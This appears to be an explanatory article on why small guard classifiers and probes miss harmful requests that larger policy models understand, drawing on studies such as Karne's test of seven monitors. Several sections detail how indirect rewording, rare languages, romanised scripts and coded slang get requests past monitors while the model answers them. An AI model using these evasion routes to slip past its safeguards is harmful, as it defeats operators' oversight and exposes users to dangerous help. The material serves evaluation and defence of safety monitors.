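# Knowledge gaps between guard classifiers and the models they screen

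## What a guard classifier is and why it can know less than the model it screens

A guard classifier, or guard, is a machine-learning model that reads the text going into or coming out of a large language model and flags harmful content. The large model that answers users is called the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses the next action. This differs from a safety policy, which is a written list of rules. Operators add guards because refusal training, which teaches the policy model to turn down harmful requests, still fails too often to rely on alone.

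Guards are usually far smaller than the models they protect, because a guard has to read every message and the operator pays for each reading. A smaller model has generally learned less, including fewer languages and less slang. The knowledge gap is the resulting difference between what the guard understands and what the larger model understands. Because of this gap, a guard can let through a harmful request it doesn't understand, and the larger model can still answer it competently. The practical question is how much a guard must know relative to the model it protects.

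### One request through a deployed system

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, which illustrates that a guard is separate from the model it screens. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had added safeguards that blocked work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

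Suppose a user asks Fable 5 a question about toxicology, and a guard scores the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such guards as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful answers. If the guard flags the question, the system hands it to Claude Opus 5, a capable model with less biological ability, which answers instead. If the guard does not flag it, Fable 5 starts to write, and a guard checks the answer too.

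An answer may only make sense next to its question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a guard that reads both. It first reads the request alone, then reads the answer together with the request, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, while the policy model is still writing. They trained one such guard from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to watch the much larger Claude Opus 4.

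When a guard flags an exchange, the operator can switch to a weaker model, refuse the request, cut the answer short, or pass the exchange to a second guard that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system in which the first guard screened all the traffic and sent roughly a tenth of it to a guard about three times its size. Because a flag from the first guard only led to a closer look, the system could tolerate many false alarms at that stage.

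According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026), most production systems place one filter before the model and another after it. When the policy model works as an agent, a guard can also read the model's actions with its tools. *UniGuard* (2026) includes one such guard, AgentDoG, in its comparisons. AgentDoG looks for risks that build up over many steps of tool use.

### Kinds of guard, and their sizes

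The most common kind of guard is a small language model that a developer has trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. Meta made Llama Guard from its own Llama models, and the research institute Ai2 made WildGuard from a Mistral model. *TRACE* (2026) lists more guards and their base models. A guard starts with the languages and facts its base model learned.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) puts current open guards at 1 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), though some are smaller or larger. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents guards of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and compares them with guards including the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. The smallest guards are encoders, which take in a whole text and return scores without generating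 words. The encoder GLiGuard has 300 million parameters, and *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents some encoders with fewer than 100 million.

Other guards take a written policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the guard. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models have 20 and 120 billion parameters, which is large for guards. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that label content under whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI recommends them for nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle badly, where speed matters less. PolicyGuard, with 4 billion parameters, and DynaGuard, with 8 billion, are smaller guards that also read a policy. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a default policy of more than 80 risk types, which operators can adapt to their product or to regional constraints.

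A probe is a very small classifier that a developer trains on the policy model's internal activations instead of on text. These activations are the long lists of numbers that the policy model computes for each token as it processes a message. The probe that Khatri and colleagues trained has 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% of the 8-billion-parameter model it sits on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes in Gemini. Because a probe uses the policy model's own processing of the message, it ought to suffer less from a knowledge gap. But it still has to learn from examples which activations indicate harm, and what it learns does not always generalize. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

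Policy models are much larger. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at any one time. An 8-billion-parameter guard screening it would have 1/350 of its total parameters and 1/13 of its active ones. The active count mostly determines how much computation the model needs to run, while the total limits how much it can have memorised, so the 350-fold difference is probably the better guide to the gap in knowledge.

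### Thresholds and error counts

A guard typically returns a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the guard flags every message that scores above it. The following example applies two thresholds to an invented test set of 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Harmful requests (100) | Harmless requests (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at threshold 0.5 | 80 | 45 |
| Passed at threshold 0.5 | 20 | 855 |
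| Flagged at threshold 0.3 | 90 | 180 |
| Passed at threshold 0.3 | 10 | 720 |

Recall is the share of harmful items the guard flags, which is 80% at the higher threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines recall and precision into one score from 0 to 100, using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 71. At the lower threshold, recall rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%, but F1 drops to 49.

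AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request (90,000 pairs here) in which the harmful one has the higher score. An AUC of 1 means the harmful request always scores higher, and guessing would give 0.5.

Test sets disagree about where to draw the line between safe and unsafe, which is partly a matter of taste. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which operators can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On two English benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat. Since the same guard produced all four scores, a difference of ten or fifteen points between two guards may be weak evidence about either guard's knowledge.

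F1 on a test set is also a poor predictor of F1 on real traffic. If the invented guard, at threshold 0.5, screens 100,000 requests of which only 100 are harmful, its recall is still 80% and its false-positive rate still 5%, but it raises 4,995 false alarms for its 80 correct flags, and F1 falls to 3. Deployed guards have to flag a much smaller share of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their more compute-intensive guard so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Measuring false alarms requires harmless test items, which many safety benchmarks lack. Cruz Filho and colleagues set aside 600 harmless prompts for this purpose, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of its harmless test prompts.

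Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but retraining can do better. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the guard's rules in more detail and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new guard would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research questions.

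None of these measures reveals a knowledge gap unless someone splits the test set. Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful requests were in Amharic and the guard missed all ten. Recall is 80% overall, 89% on the other ninety requests, and zero in Amharic. A lower threshold would not rescue it. A guard that cannot read Amharic gives harmful and harmless Amharic messages much the same scores, so its AUC in that language is close to 0.5, and the operator can choose only between letting nearly all of them through and blocking nearly all of them. (How much the ten misses matter depends on whether the policy model would have answered those requests.)

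### Who understands the message

For any given message there are four possibilities.

| Who understands it | If the message is harmful | If the message is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | The guard may still misjudge it | The guard may flag it for resembling something harmful |
| Only the guard | A flag stops a request that the policy model could not have helped with much | A false alarm costs the user a poor answer |
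| Only the policy model | The guard may pass it, and the policy model may answer it well | The guard may flag it just for being unfamiliar |
| Neither model | The reply is probably useless | The reply is probably useless |

Understanding comes in degrees, so real messages fall between the rows of the table. English benchmarks mostly test messages that both models understand, where the result depends on the guard's judgement and its threshold.

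When the guard understands a harmful request but the policy model does not, blocking the request usually prevents little harm. A policy model that cannot follow a request in Quechua for help with forged papers will not give a forger much help. The operator mostly notices false alarms. For example, a guard that has learned drug slang may flag a skier's question about snow, which the policy model would have answered as a question about the weather. The exception is a policy model that passes on text it does not understand, such as an agent that posts messages for its user.

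The danger arises when the policy model understands a harmful request and the guard does not, because the guard lets the request through and the policy model can then follow it. The answer is likely to be in the same language or idiom, so a guard that missed the request may well miss the answer too, leaving the policy model's own refusal training as the only safeguard. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Taken literally, that requires a guard as capable as the policy model, which could double the cost of running the system. On a weaker reading, the guard only needs to understand requests as well as the policy model does. It would need to recognise what a chemistry question is about, for example, but not be able to answer it.

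A knowledge gap can also hurt harmless users, because some guards block requests they process poorly. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that the verdicts of small guards depend on the language of the request, and that this effect is stronger for rarer languages.

When neither model understands the language of a message, usually nothing happens. But if the operator switches to a newer policy model that has learned the language and keeps the same guard, the guard still can't read the message and lets it through to a model that now understands it.

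### What the guard may be missing

The most obvious gap is in a language or script. A guard's training data may include very little Amharic. Or the guard may handle Hindi in its usual Devanagari script but make mistakes on romanised Hindi, which is written in Latin letters, as many people type it.

A guard may also have learned every word in a message but not a relevant cultural fact or norm. A request for a rude joke about the king is unremarkable in Sweden, but publishing the joke in Thailand can lead to a prison sentence. The two requests can't be distinguished by their wording. Stepanov and Smechov point out that some culturally specific harms have no English counterpart. Translating an English test set into Thai will therefore miss them.

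Subcultures also have their own vocabulary. Much of it is coded speech, words that carry a second meaning for the group and look harmless to outsiders. For example, neo-Nazis use "88" to mean "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but most readers see only a number. Fluency in the language doesn't reveal these second meanings, because the words are ordinary ones, and groups can replace them whenever outsiders learn what they mean.

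These knowledge gaps are different from errors of judgment, where a guard understands a message but judges it wrongly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well ten frontier language models and five policy-reading guards applied rules included in the input, and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depended on another. Limited vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause, since the frontier models failed too. *ConsisGuard* (2026) deals with a related fault, in which a guard writes out its reasoning but can then give a verdict that disagrees with it.

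*GrandGuard* (2026), a study of elderly people's conversations with chatbots, is probably another case of bad judgement. The guards and moderation tools it tested caught between 5.7% and 38.0% of the risky prompts. The best was OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard, whose vocabulary almost certainly covered what older people ask about. It more likely missed prompts because its concept of harm left out things that are dangerous mainly to older people.

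Even complete knowledge would not make a guard perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies no computer program can decide in every case whether an output is forbidden. If the screened model could in principle produce any text, every guard for such a policy misjudges infinitely many outputs.

A rough way to tell missing knowledge from bad judgement is to rewrite the message in plain English, spelling out any local fact or coded term, and run the guard again. If the guard passed the original but flags the rewrite, it probably lacked knowledge. If it passes both, the fault is more likely in its judgement or its rules. The test somewhat overstates the guard's judgement, because the rewrite is also easier to judge.

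## Judging a guard on the requests the model would answer

Recall gives every harmful request equal weight, whether or not the policy model would have answered it. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful requests, of which the policy model refuses 90 and answers 10. A guard that flags only the 90 refused requests has a recall of 90% but prevents no harmful answers, while a guard that flags only the other 10 has a recall of 10% and prevents all of them.

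These two guards differ in their recall on answered requests, which are the harmful requests that the policy model complies with when no guard is present. Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little, and missing one usually does no harm. Such flags still have some value, because models refuse inconsistently and an operator may use them to find abusive accounts.

Safety figures for whole systems can hide the same problem, because they add the guard's blocks to the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. When their guard blocked a request, the system returned a fixed refusal text without calling the model, so they could identify the guard's blocks by matching that text exactly. In one comparison, two systems refused 100 and 91 of the same 100 harmful requests. The guard accounted for 99 of the refusals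 in the first system. In the second, the model made all 91 refusals because the guard could not read the form the requests came in.

Even this count doesn't show how much a guard adds, because the model might have refused the 99 requests too. Checking this requires running the model on them with the guard switched off.

### Harm passed

For one kind of content, such as requests in one language, the expected number of harmful answers that get past the guard is:

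harm passed = number of harmful requests × chance that the model answers harmfully × chance that the guard misses those answered requests

Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful requests in three languages.

| Language | Harmful requests | Chance the model answers | Chance the guard misses an answered request | Harm passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Language A | 100 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 21 |
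| Language B | 100 | 0.02 | 0.95 | about 2 |

Language A accounts for a tenth of the requests and about half of the harm. Lowering the guard's miss rate in A to its English level would stop 13 or 14 harmful answers, while perfect recall in language B would stop only two. A team that ranked languages by recall would still start with B, where the guard's recall is lowest.

The low figure for B is plausible. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and often found "incidental non-assistance", where a model that hasn't recognised any harm still fails to help because its reply is garbled or incomplete. But if the operator switched to a policy model that answered 30% of the harmful requests in B, the same guard would let through about 28 harmful answers there, more than in either of the other languages.

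The last factor in the formula has to be the guard's miss rate on the requests the model answers. The guard's overall miss rate can be used instead only if the guard misses the same share of answered requests as refused ones.

### Karne's test of seven monitors

Guards perform differently on requests the model refuses and requests it would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested guards on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each request at three levels of explicitness: indirect, which only implies the aim; direct, which states it plainly; and blunt, which states it with nothing softened. Two language models, one of which had also done most of the rewriting, checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Two people checked a sample of 100 and judged the intent unchanged in 97% and 100%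 of cases.

The policy model was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version. Karne calls these requests flipped.

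Karne graded the answers against the original request, to check whether the softer requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human annotators judged nearly all of the answers they reviewed to be harmful.

The study tested four guards that read the request and three monitors that read Gemma's activations. Two of the monitors were trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, checks whether the activations are closer to the average for known harmful prompts or for known harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The table shows the results for indirect wording, with the flipped requests in the last column.

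| Monitor | Recall on the 307 refused requests | Recall on the 340 answered requests | Ratio | Flipped requests passed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
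| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the direct requests, an excellent score by benchmark standards, but only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The largest guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, came closest to treating refused and answered requests alike when the wording was indirect. When the wording was direct, it caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones.

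Using the overall miss rate in the formula would badly underestimate how many answered requests get past the guard here. The attention probe flagged 45% of all the indirect requests, which suggests that it would miss about 187 of the 340 answered ones, but it missed about 265. The probe's AUC of 0.92 on the indirect requests doesn't show this problem either.

Loosening the threshold helped some guards much more than others. At a false-positive rate of 10%, Llama Guard 3 still passed 272 of the flipped requests, but WildGuard passed only 39. Karne concludes that loosening does not close the gap, and the ratio did stay above one for every monitor, but for three of the four guards it had fallen to 1.1 or 1.2 at that rate. Few operators, however, could accept flagging one harmless message in ten. The counts also depend on the harmless text used to set the threshold. When Karne reset the thresholds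 on a second collection of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildGuard passed 258 flipped requests instead of 177.

Severity is unlikely to explain the whole gap in recall, even though the model may be answering less serious requests, which a guard has less reason to flag. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, recall pooled over the four guards was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Requests within a category can still differ in severity.

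Karne repeated the guard tests with Qwen3-32B as the policy model. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests, and the best guard passed 195 of the model's 470 flipped requests. The guards' scores did not change, because a guard that reads only the request gives the same score whichever model it screens. Even so, Llama Guard 3's ratio for indirect wording fell from 6.4 to 3.4. Recall on answered requests therefore depends on both the guard and the model, so a guard's developer can't publish a single figure that holds for every customer.

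### Failures shared by guard and model

Karne's explanation is that both the policy model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, the study measured how far each request's activations lay along the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, in standard deviations of the harmless prompts. Inside Gemma, the flipped requests scored 3.8 standard deviations lower in the version Gemma answered than in the blunt version, and inside Qwen3Guard they scored 2.1 lower.

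A second experiment changed Qwen3Guard's activations but not the text of the requests. Karne computed the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect wording, then added it to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share of these requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, while a change computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is one intervention on one guard, but it is good evidence that bluntness alone can decide the verdict.

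A second monitor might cover a weakness that the guard and model share. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request when either monitor flagged it. The best pair let through 108 flipped requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 when its threshold was set to allow the same rate. When each combination could flag at most 1% of harmless prompts in total, no pair using this rule beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for only one pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 133. Under the same limit, flagging a request when any of the seven monitors flagged it let through 184.

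Karne attributes this to monitors missing the same requests, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than they would have if their failures were independent. But the excess was often small. The best pair under the 1% limit let through 163 flipped requests. With independent failures it would have let through 149, only slightly fewer than the 153 that the best single monitor let through. Much of the pairs' poor performance probably comes from the limit on false positives, since two monitors that share it must each use a stricter threshold.

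Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a much larger overlap in errors among language models that judge an AI agent's proposed actions. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, where independent errors would give 1.1%. One of those judges and a layer of fixed text-matching rules both missed the same 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors. Some actions are hard for any judge, and Yang estimates that this accounts for between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges. The result suggests that an operator gains more from a second monitor if it is of a different kind. But rules only work where someone has written them, and they missed 53% on a set of actions from outside their intended domain.

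Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models and reached a similar result to Karne's. They asked how many more harmful requests a monitor catches than the model's own refusals do, at the same false-positive rate, and split the difference into two parts:

gain = share answered × recall on answered requests − share refused × miss rate on refused requests

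For the best-known monitor in the study, Latent Guard read just before the reply begins, the typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests. The monitor caught 18% of the requests the model did not refuse, or 12% of all harmful requests, and missed 6% of those it did refuse, or 2% of the total. In a deployed system the model would still refuse the requests the monitor missed in that second group, so only the additional 12% matters.

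Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the requests that counted as answered, and its recall on refused requests was 4.2 times as high. Activation monitors are a limited remedy because reading the model's internals may not give an independent check. Every monitor that clearly beat the model's own refusals was largely detecting the model's decision to refuse, so it tended to miss requests the model was willing to answer.

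Mishra and colleagues' 19% is not a clean measure of recall on answered requests, because they counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They had 135 such replies to harmful requests checked, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in words not on the list. Karne's labels are better evidence because they came from a language model that read each reply.

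### Training a guard to look past wording

Karne also tried to repair Qwen3Guard by training it further, using 450 of the 647 requests. Karne kept the other 197 for testing, including 105 that Gemma answered in their indirect version. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column of the table uses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

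| Added training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for shifting harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

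Training on harmful requests at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts that were worded indirectly, because every indirect request in its training data was labelled unsafe. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of these false alarms. The guard still flagged harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The last version halved those errors but still flagged about twelve times as many of these prompts as the original guard.

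A looser threshold explains only part of the improvement. When Karne loosened the original guard's threshold until it flagged 8% of the XSTest prompts, the guard caught 62% of the answered requests. The version trained on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels caught 89% while flagging 9.4% of the XSTest prompts. Its average recall on 24 outside benchmarks also rose, from 44% to 55%. Llama Guard 3 improved from 5% to 90% on answered requests, but its false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words rose to 30%.

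A common remedy for false alarms is to train the guard on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from a benchmark called OR-Bench, and the results got worse. In the guard trained on originally worded requests, recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. In the guard trained on all three levels, recall stayed at 91%, but the gain on outside benchmarks disappeared. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect and all labeled safe, so the guard apparently learned that indirect wording means safe. A guard could plausibly learn the same kind of shortcut for a language, such as flagging Hausa because nearly all the Hausa in its training data was harmful.

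### What carries over to languages and slang

Every request in Karne's study was a single message in English. The guards' vocabulary presumably covered the indirect requests, since training on a few hundred examples would not have fixed a large gap in it so quickly. The study therefore shows a shared blind spot, where the same feature of the text influences both guard and model, rather than a knowledge gap.

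The measure should carry over, because the formula doesn't depend on why the guard misses a request. It is much less clear whether Karne's ratios will. Refusal training and guard training both rely heavily on English, so both may be weaker in the same languages, which would make recall on answered requests low there too. But if a model answers harmful requests in some language almost at random, its answered and refused requests will be much alike, so the guard's recall will be similar on both and the ratio will be close to one. With slang, a policy model that recognises a coded term may refuse a request because of it, while the guard misses the request. All of this is inference and has not been tested.

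Karne's figures also leave out guards that check the answer. An indirect request can produce an explicit answer, which a guard on the output might flag. A system that guards both the request and the answer would probably pass fewer harmful answers than the table indicates. The second check would help much less in a language that the guard can't read.

### Running the measurement for each language

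A team needs harmful and harmless requests in each language, preferably written or adapted by people who speak it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two open models in ten languages and found literal translation insufficient. Some requests stopped being harmful, including one about copying a T.S. Eliot poem whose copyright had expired in Canada, where the people assessing the Cantonese answers were based.

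The next step is to send every harmful request to the policy model several times with the guard off. Karne's rule counts a request as answered if at least one reply complies. With eight replies per request, a request that the model complies with one time in ten has a 57% chance of being counted as answered. That rule suits users who keep trying. For users who ask once, the formula should use the average share of replies that comply, and each request should count towards the guard's recall in proportion to its share of complying replies.

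Someone then has to judge the replies, and outside English this is probably the weakest step. The judge must separate harmful help from refusals and from useless text, such as garbled replies. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 20 of 1,000 requests and produces garbled text for the rest. If the judge marks those 20 as harmful but also marks a tenth of the garbled replies, it adds 98 false cases, and about five-sixths of the requests counted as answered received only garbled text. The guard's recall on that set would be a very poor measure of how well it catches requests the model would answer.

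Language models are convenient judges, but their labels need checking in each language. Vij and colleagues found that their judge model's labels differed from those of human annotators on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In these disagreements, the judge had most often accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Karne's judge also undercounted compliance, even in English. Speakers of each language should therefore label a random sample of replies, including some that the judge labeled harmless.

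The team then runs the guard on all the requests at its production threshold and computes recall separately for those the model answered and those it refused. It should report the false-positive rate in the same language next to these figures, because a guard that flags everything in Wolof has perfect recall in Wolof. In African languages, Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while most other guards tended to flag harmless requests. If the system also has a guard on the output, the team should count an answer as passed only when both guards miss it.

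Recall on answered requests is hard to estimate precisely because the sample is usually small. With 50 answered requests and a recall of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Collecting those 50 takes 500 harmful requests if the model answers 10% of them, and 2,500 if it answers 2%. A precise estimate matters less at 2%, because no more than about 20 of every 1,000 harmful requests would produce a harmful answer even if the guard missed every one. The team may decide that knowing this limit is enough.

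To calculate from these rates how much harm gets past the guard, the team also has to estimate how many harmful requests users send in each language. Operators might normally take this from the guard's own flags, but those counts are unreliable for a language the guard can't process. Speakers of the language can instead read a random sample of the traffic, though this is slow when harmful requests are rare.

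The measurement applies to only one policy model. When the operator replaces that model, a request guard's scores remain valid, but the team has to sample and judge the new model's answers, then recompute recall on the requests that model answers.

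## How size and training data set a guard's vocabulary

A guard gets most of its vocabulary from its base model, before anyone trains it to recognise harm. The base model's developers first fix how it splits text into tokens, then pretrain it on a very large amount of ordinary text, from which it learns languages and facts. Fine-tuning on examples labelled safe or unsafe comes last, and mainly teaches the guard which of the things it already understands count as harmful. Any of these stages can cause a guard to miss a word, and making the guard larger helps with only some of them.

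### Splitting text into tokens

Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from the same kind of text they use for pretraining, so common words get their own token, and the tokenizer splits rare words into fragments. It therefore also splits text in a language that is rare in pretraining into more and shorter pieces, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) points out.

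*Tokka-Bench* (2026) compared seven tokenizers. The one for OpenAI's gpt-oss models uses 1.3 tokens for an average English word and 1.7 for a German one. Czech and Polish words take between 2.2 and 3.7, depending on the tokenizer. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) measured 2.7 to 3.0 tokens per word for Nepali in Latin letters. GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, split an average Hindi word into 7.5 tokens.

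A model can attach a meaning directly to a word that has its own token, but if the word is split into four pieces, the model must have seen those pieces together often enough to learn their combined meaning. This may be why some guards do badly in Icelandic. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes two small guards trained for use in 100 languages. The smaller one averaged an F1 of 78.5 in Icelandic over six test sets, but 82 to 83 in Galician, Afrikaans and Slovenian, which also use Latin letters. Bansal and Mishra attribute the gap to Icelandic's complex word forms, which break into many tokens. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

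Token splitting is probably not the main problem, though. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compared a direction in Qwen3-32B's activations, one linked to the model's assistant persona, across languages. The more web text a language had, the more closely its direction matched the English one, even after the study accounted for token splitting. Of the three models trained in the Nepali study, Gemma-2-2B split words least but still had the worst scores.

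A larger guard usually doesn't split text into better tokens. In the Nepali study, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters split all 1,000 test texts identically, and two Qwen models of different sizes also matched each other on every text. If a larger guard from the same family does better in Nepali, it's probably because it has learned more about the same tokens.

Tokenization mostly leaves coded speech intact. "Snow" is a common word, and a tokenizer handles it equally well whether the writer means weather or cocaine, but the guard has to learn the drug meaning from training.

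### How many facts a small model can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random data. Random data has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can only predict what it has memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure and an earlier estimate of 2 bits, from experiments with invented facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4.

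The invented biographies in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) each hold about 47.6 bits, not counting the person's name. At 2 bits per parameter, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters could store about 25 million of them, and one with 8 billion could store about 336 million. Real guards would hold fewer, because they also use their parameters for grammar and for judging harm.

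If each term takes 100 bits, a dictionary of 10,000 coded slang terms needs a million bits, less than a thousandth of the smaller guard's capacity. So when a small guard doesn't know a coded term, its training data probably didn't contain the term often enough, and a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause.

Whole languages take up much more capacity. Suppose, as a very rough guess, that a language needs 50,000 words at 100 bits each. Then 119 languages need about 600 million bits, which is half the capacity of the 0.6-billion-parameter guard but only 4% of the 8-billion one's. The guess could easily be several times too high or too low, and related languages share many words. But it suggests why size might matter a good deal for the hundredth language and hardly at all for the first.

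A model is more likely to retain facts it sees often in pretraining. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. They found that capacity grows in proportion to size, so an 8-billion-parameter guard would store less than 1% of those facts. A policy model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, could in principle store all of them if it holds as many facts per parameter, which isn't certain for a model that uses only a small part of its parameters at a time.

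### What Qwen3Guard learned from

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but the safety data covers far fewer. Of about 1.19 million training examples, 27% are Chinese and 22% are English. Eleven more languages, led by Korean, make up another 46%. Other languages make up the remaining 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples.

Safety examples are scarce outside Chinese and English, so the Qwen team used a translation model to put existing ones into 15 more languages. Most of the 119 languages therefore probably had few or no examples in the safety training, and the guard's ability in them comes from its base model, Qwen3. The team credits Qwen3 for the guard's results in languages with little training data.

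Fine-tuning passed on the judgement of much larger models. Several Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, labelled the training examples by vote, and their labels agreed well with a small human-labelled set (F1 above 90). But a label helps the guard only with words that appear in the example. For each category of harm, the team drew up a list of keywords (for explosives, the list included "TNT" and "black powder") and had a language model write prompts around them. A slang term missing from the lists would have reached the training set only by chance.

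### Qwen3Guard at three sizes

One developer trained all three sizes of Qwen3Guard in the same way, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of how much size helps. The table shows their F1 scores on RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic language in 40 languages. The scores are for strict mode, which counts the guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

| Language | Share of safety data | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | Gain from 0.6B to 8B |
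|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 1.9 |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 85.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 5.4 |
| French | 3.0% | 87.3 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 77.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 9.1 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 68.2 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 7.1 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 12.7 |
| 30 other languages (average) | at most 14% | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 11.7 |

Increasing a guard's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters barely changes its English score but cuts the gap between English and the 30 other languages from 18 points to about 8. The gains show no sign of shrinking, since the last doubling, from 4 to 8 billion, added 4.1 points in those languages, more than the average doubling before it.

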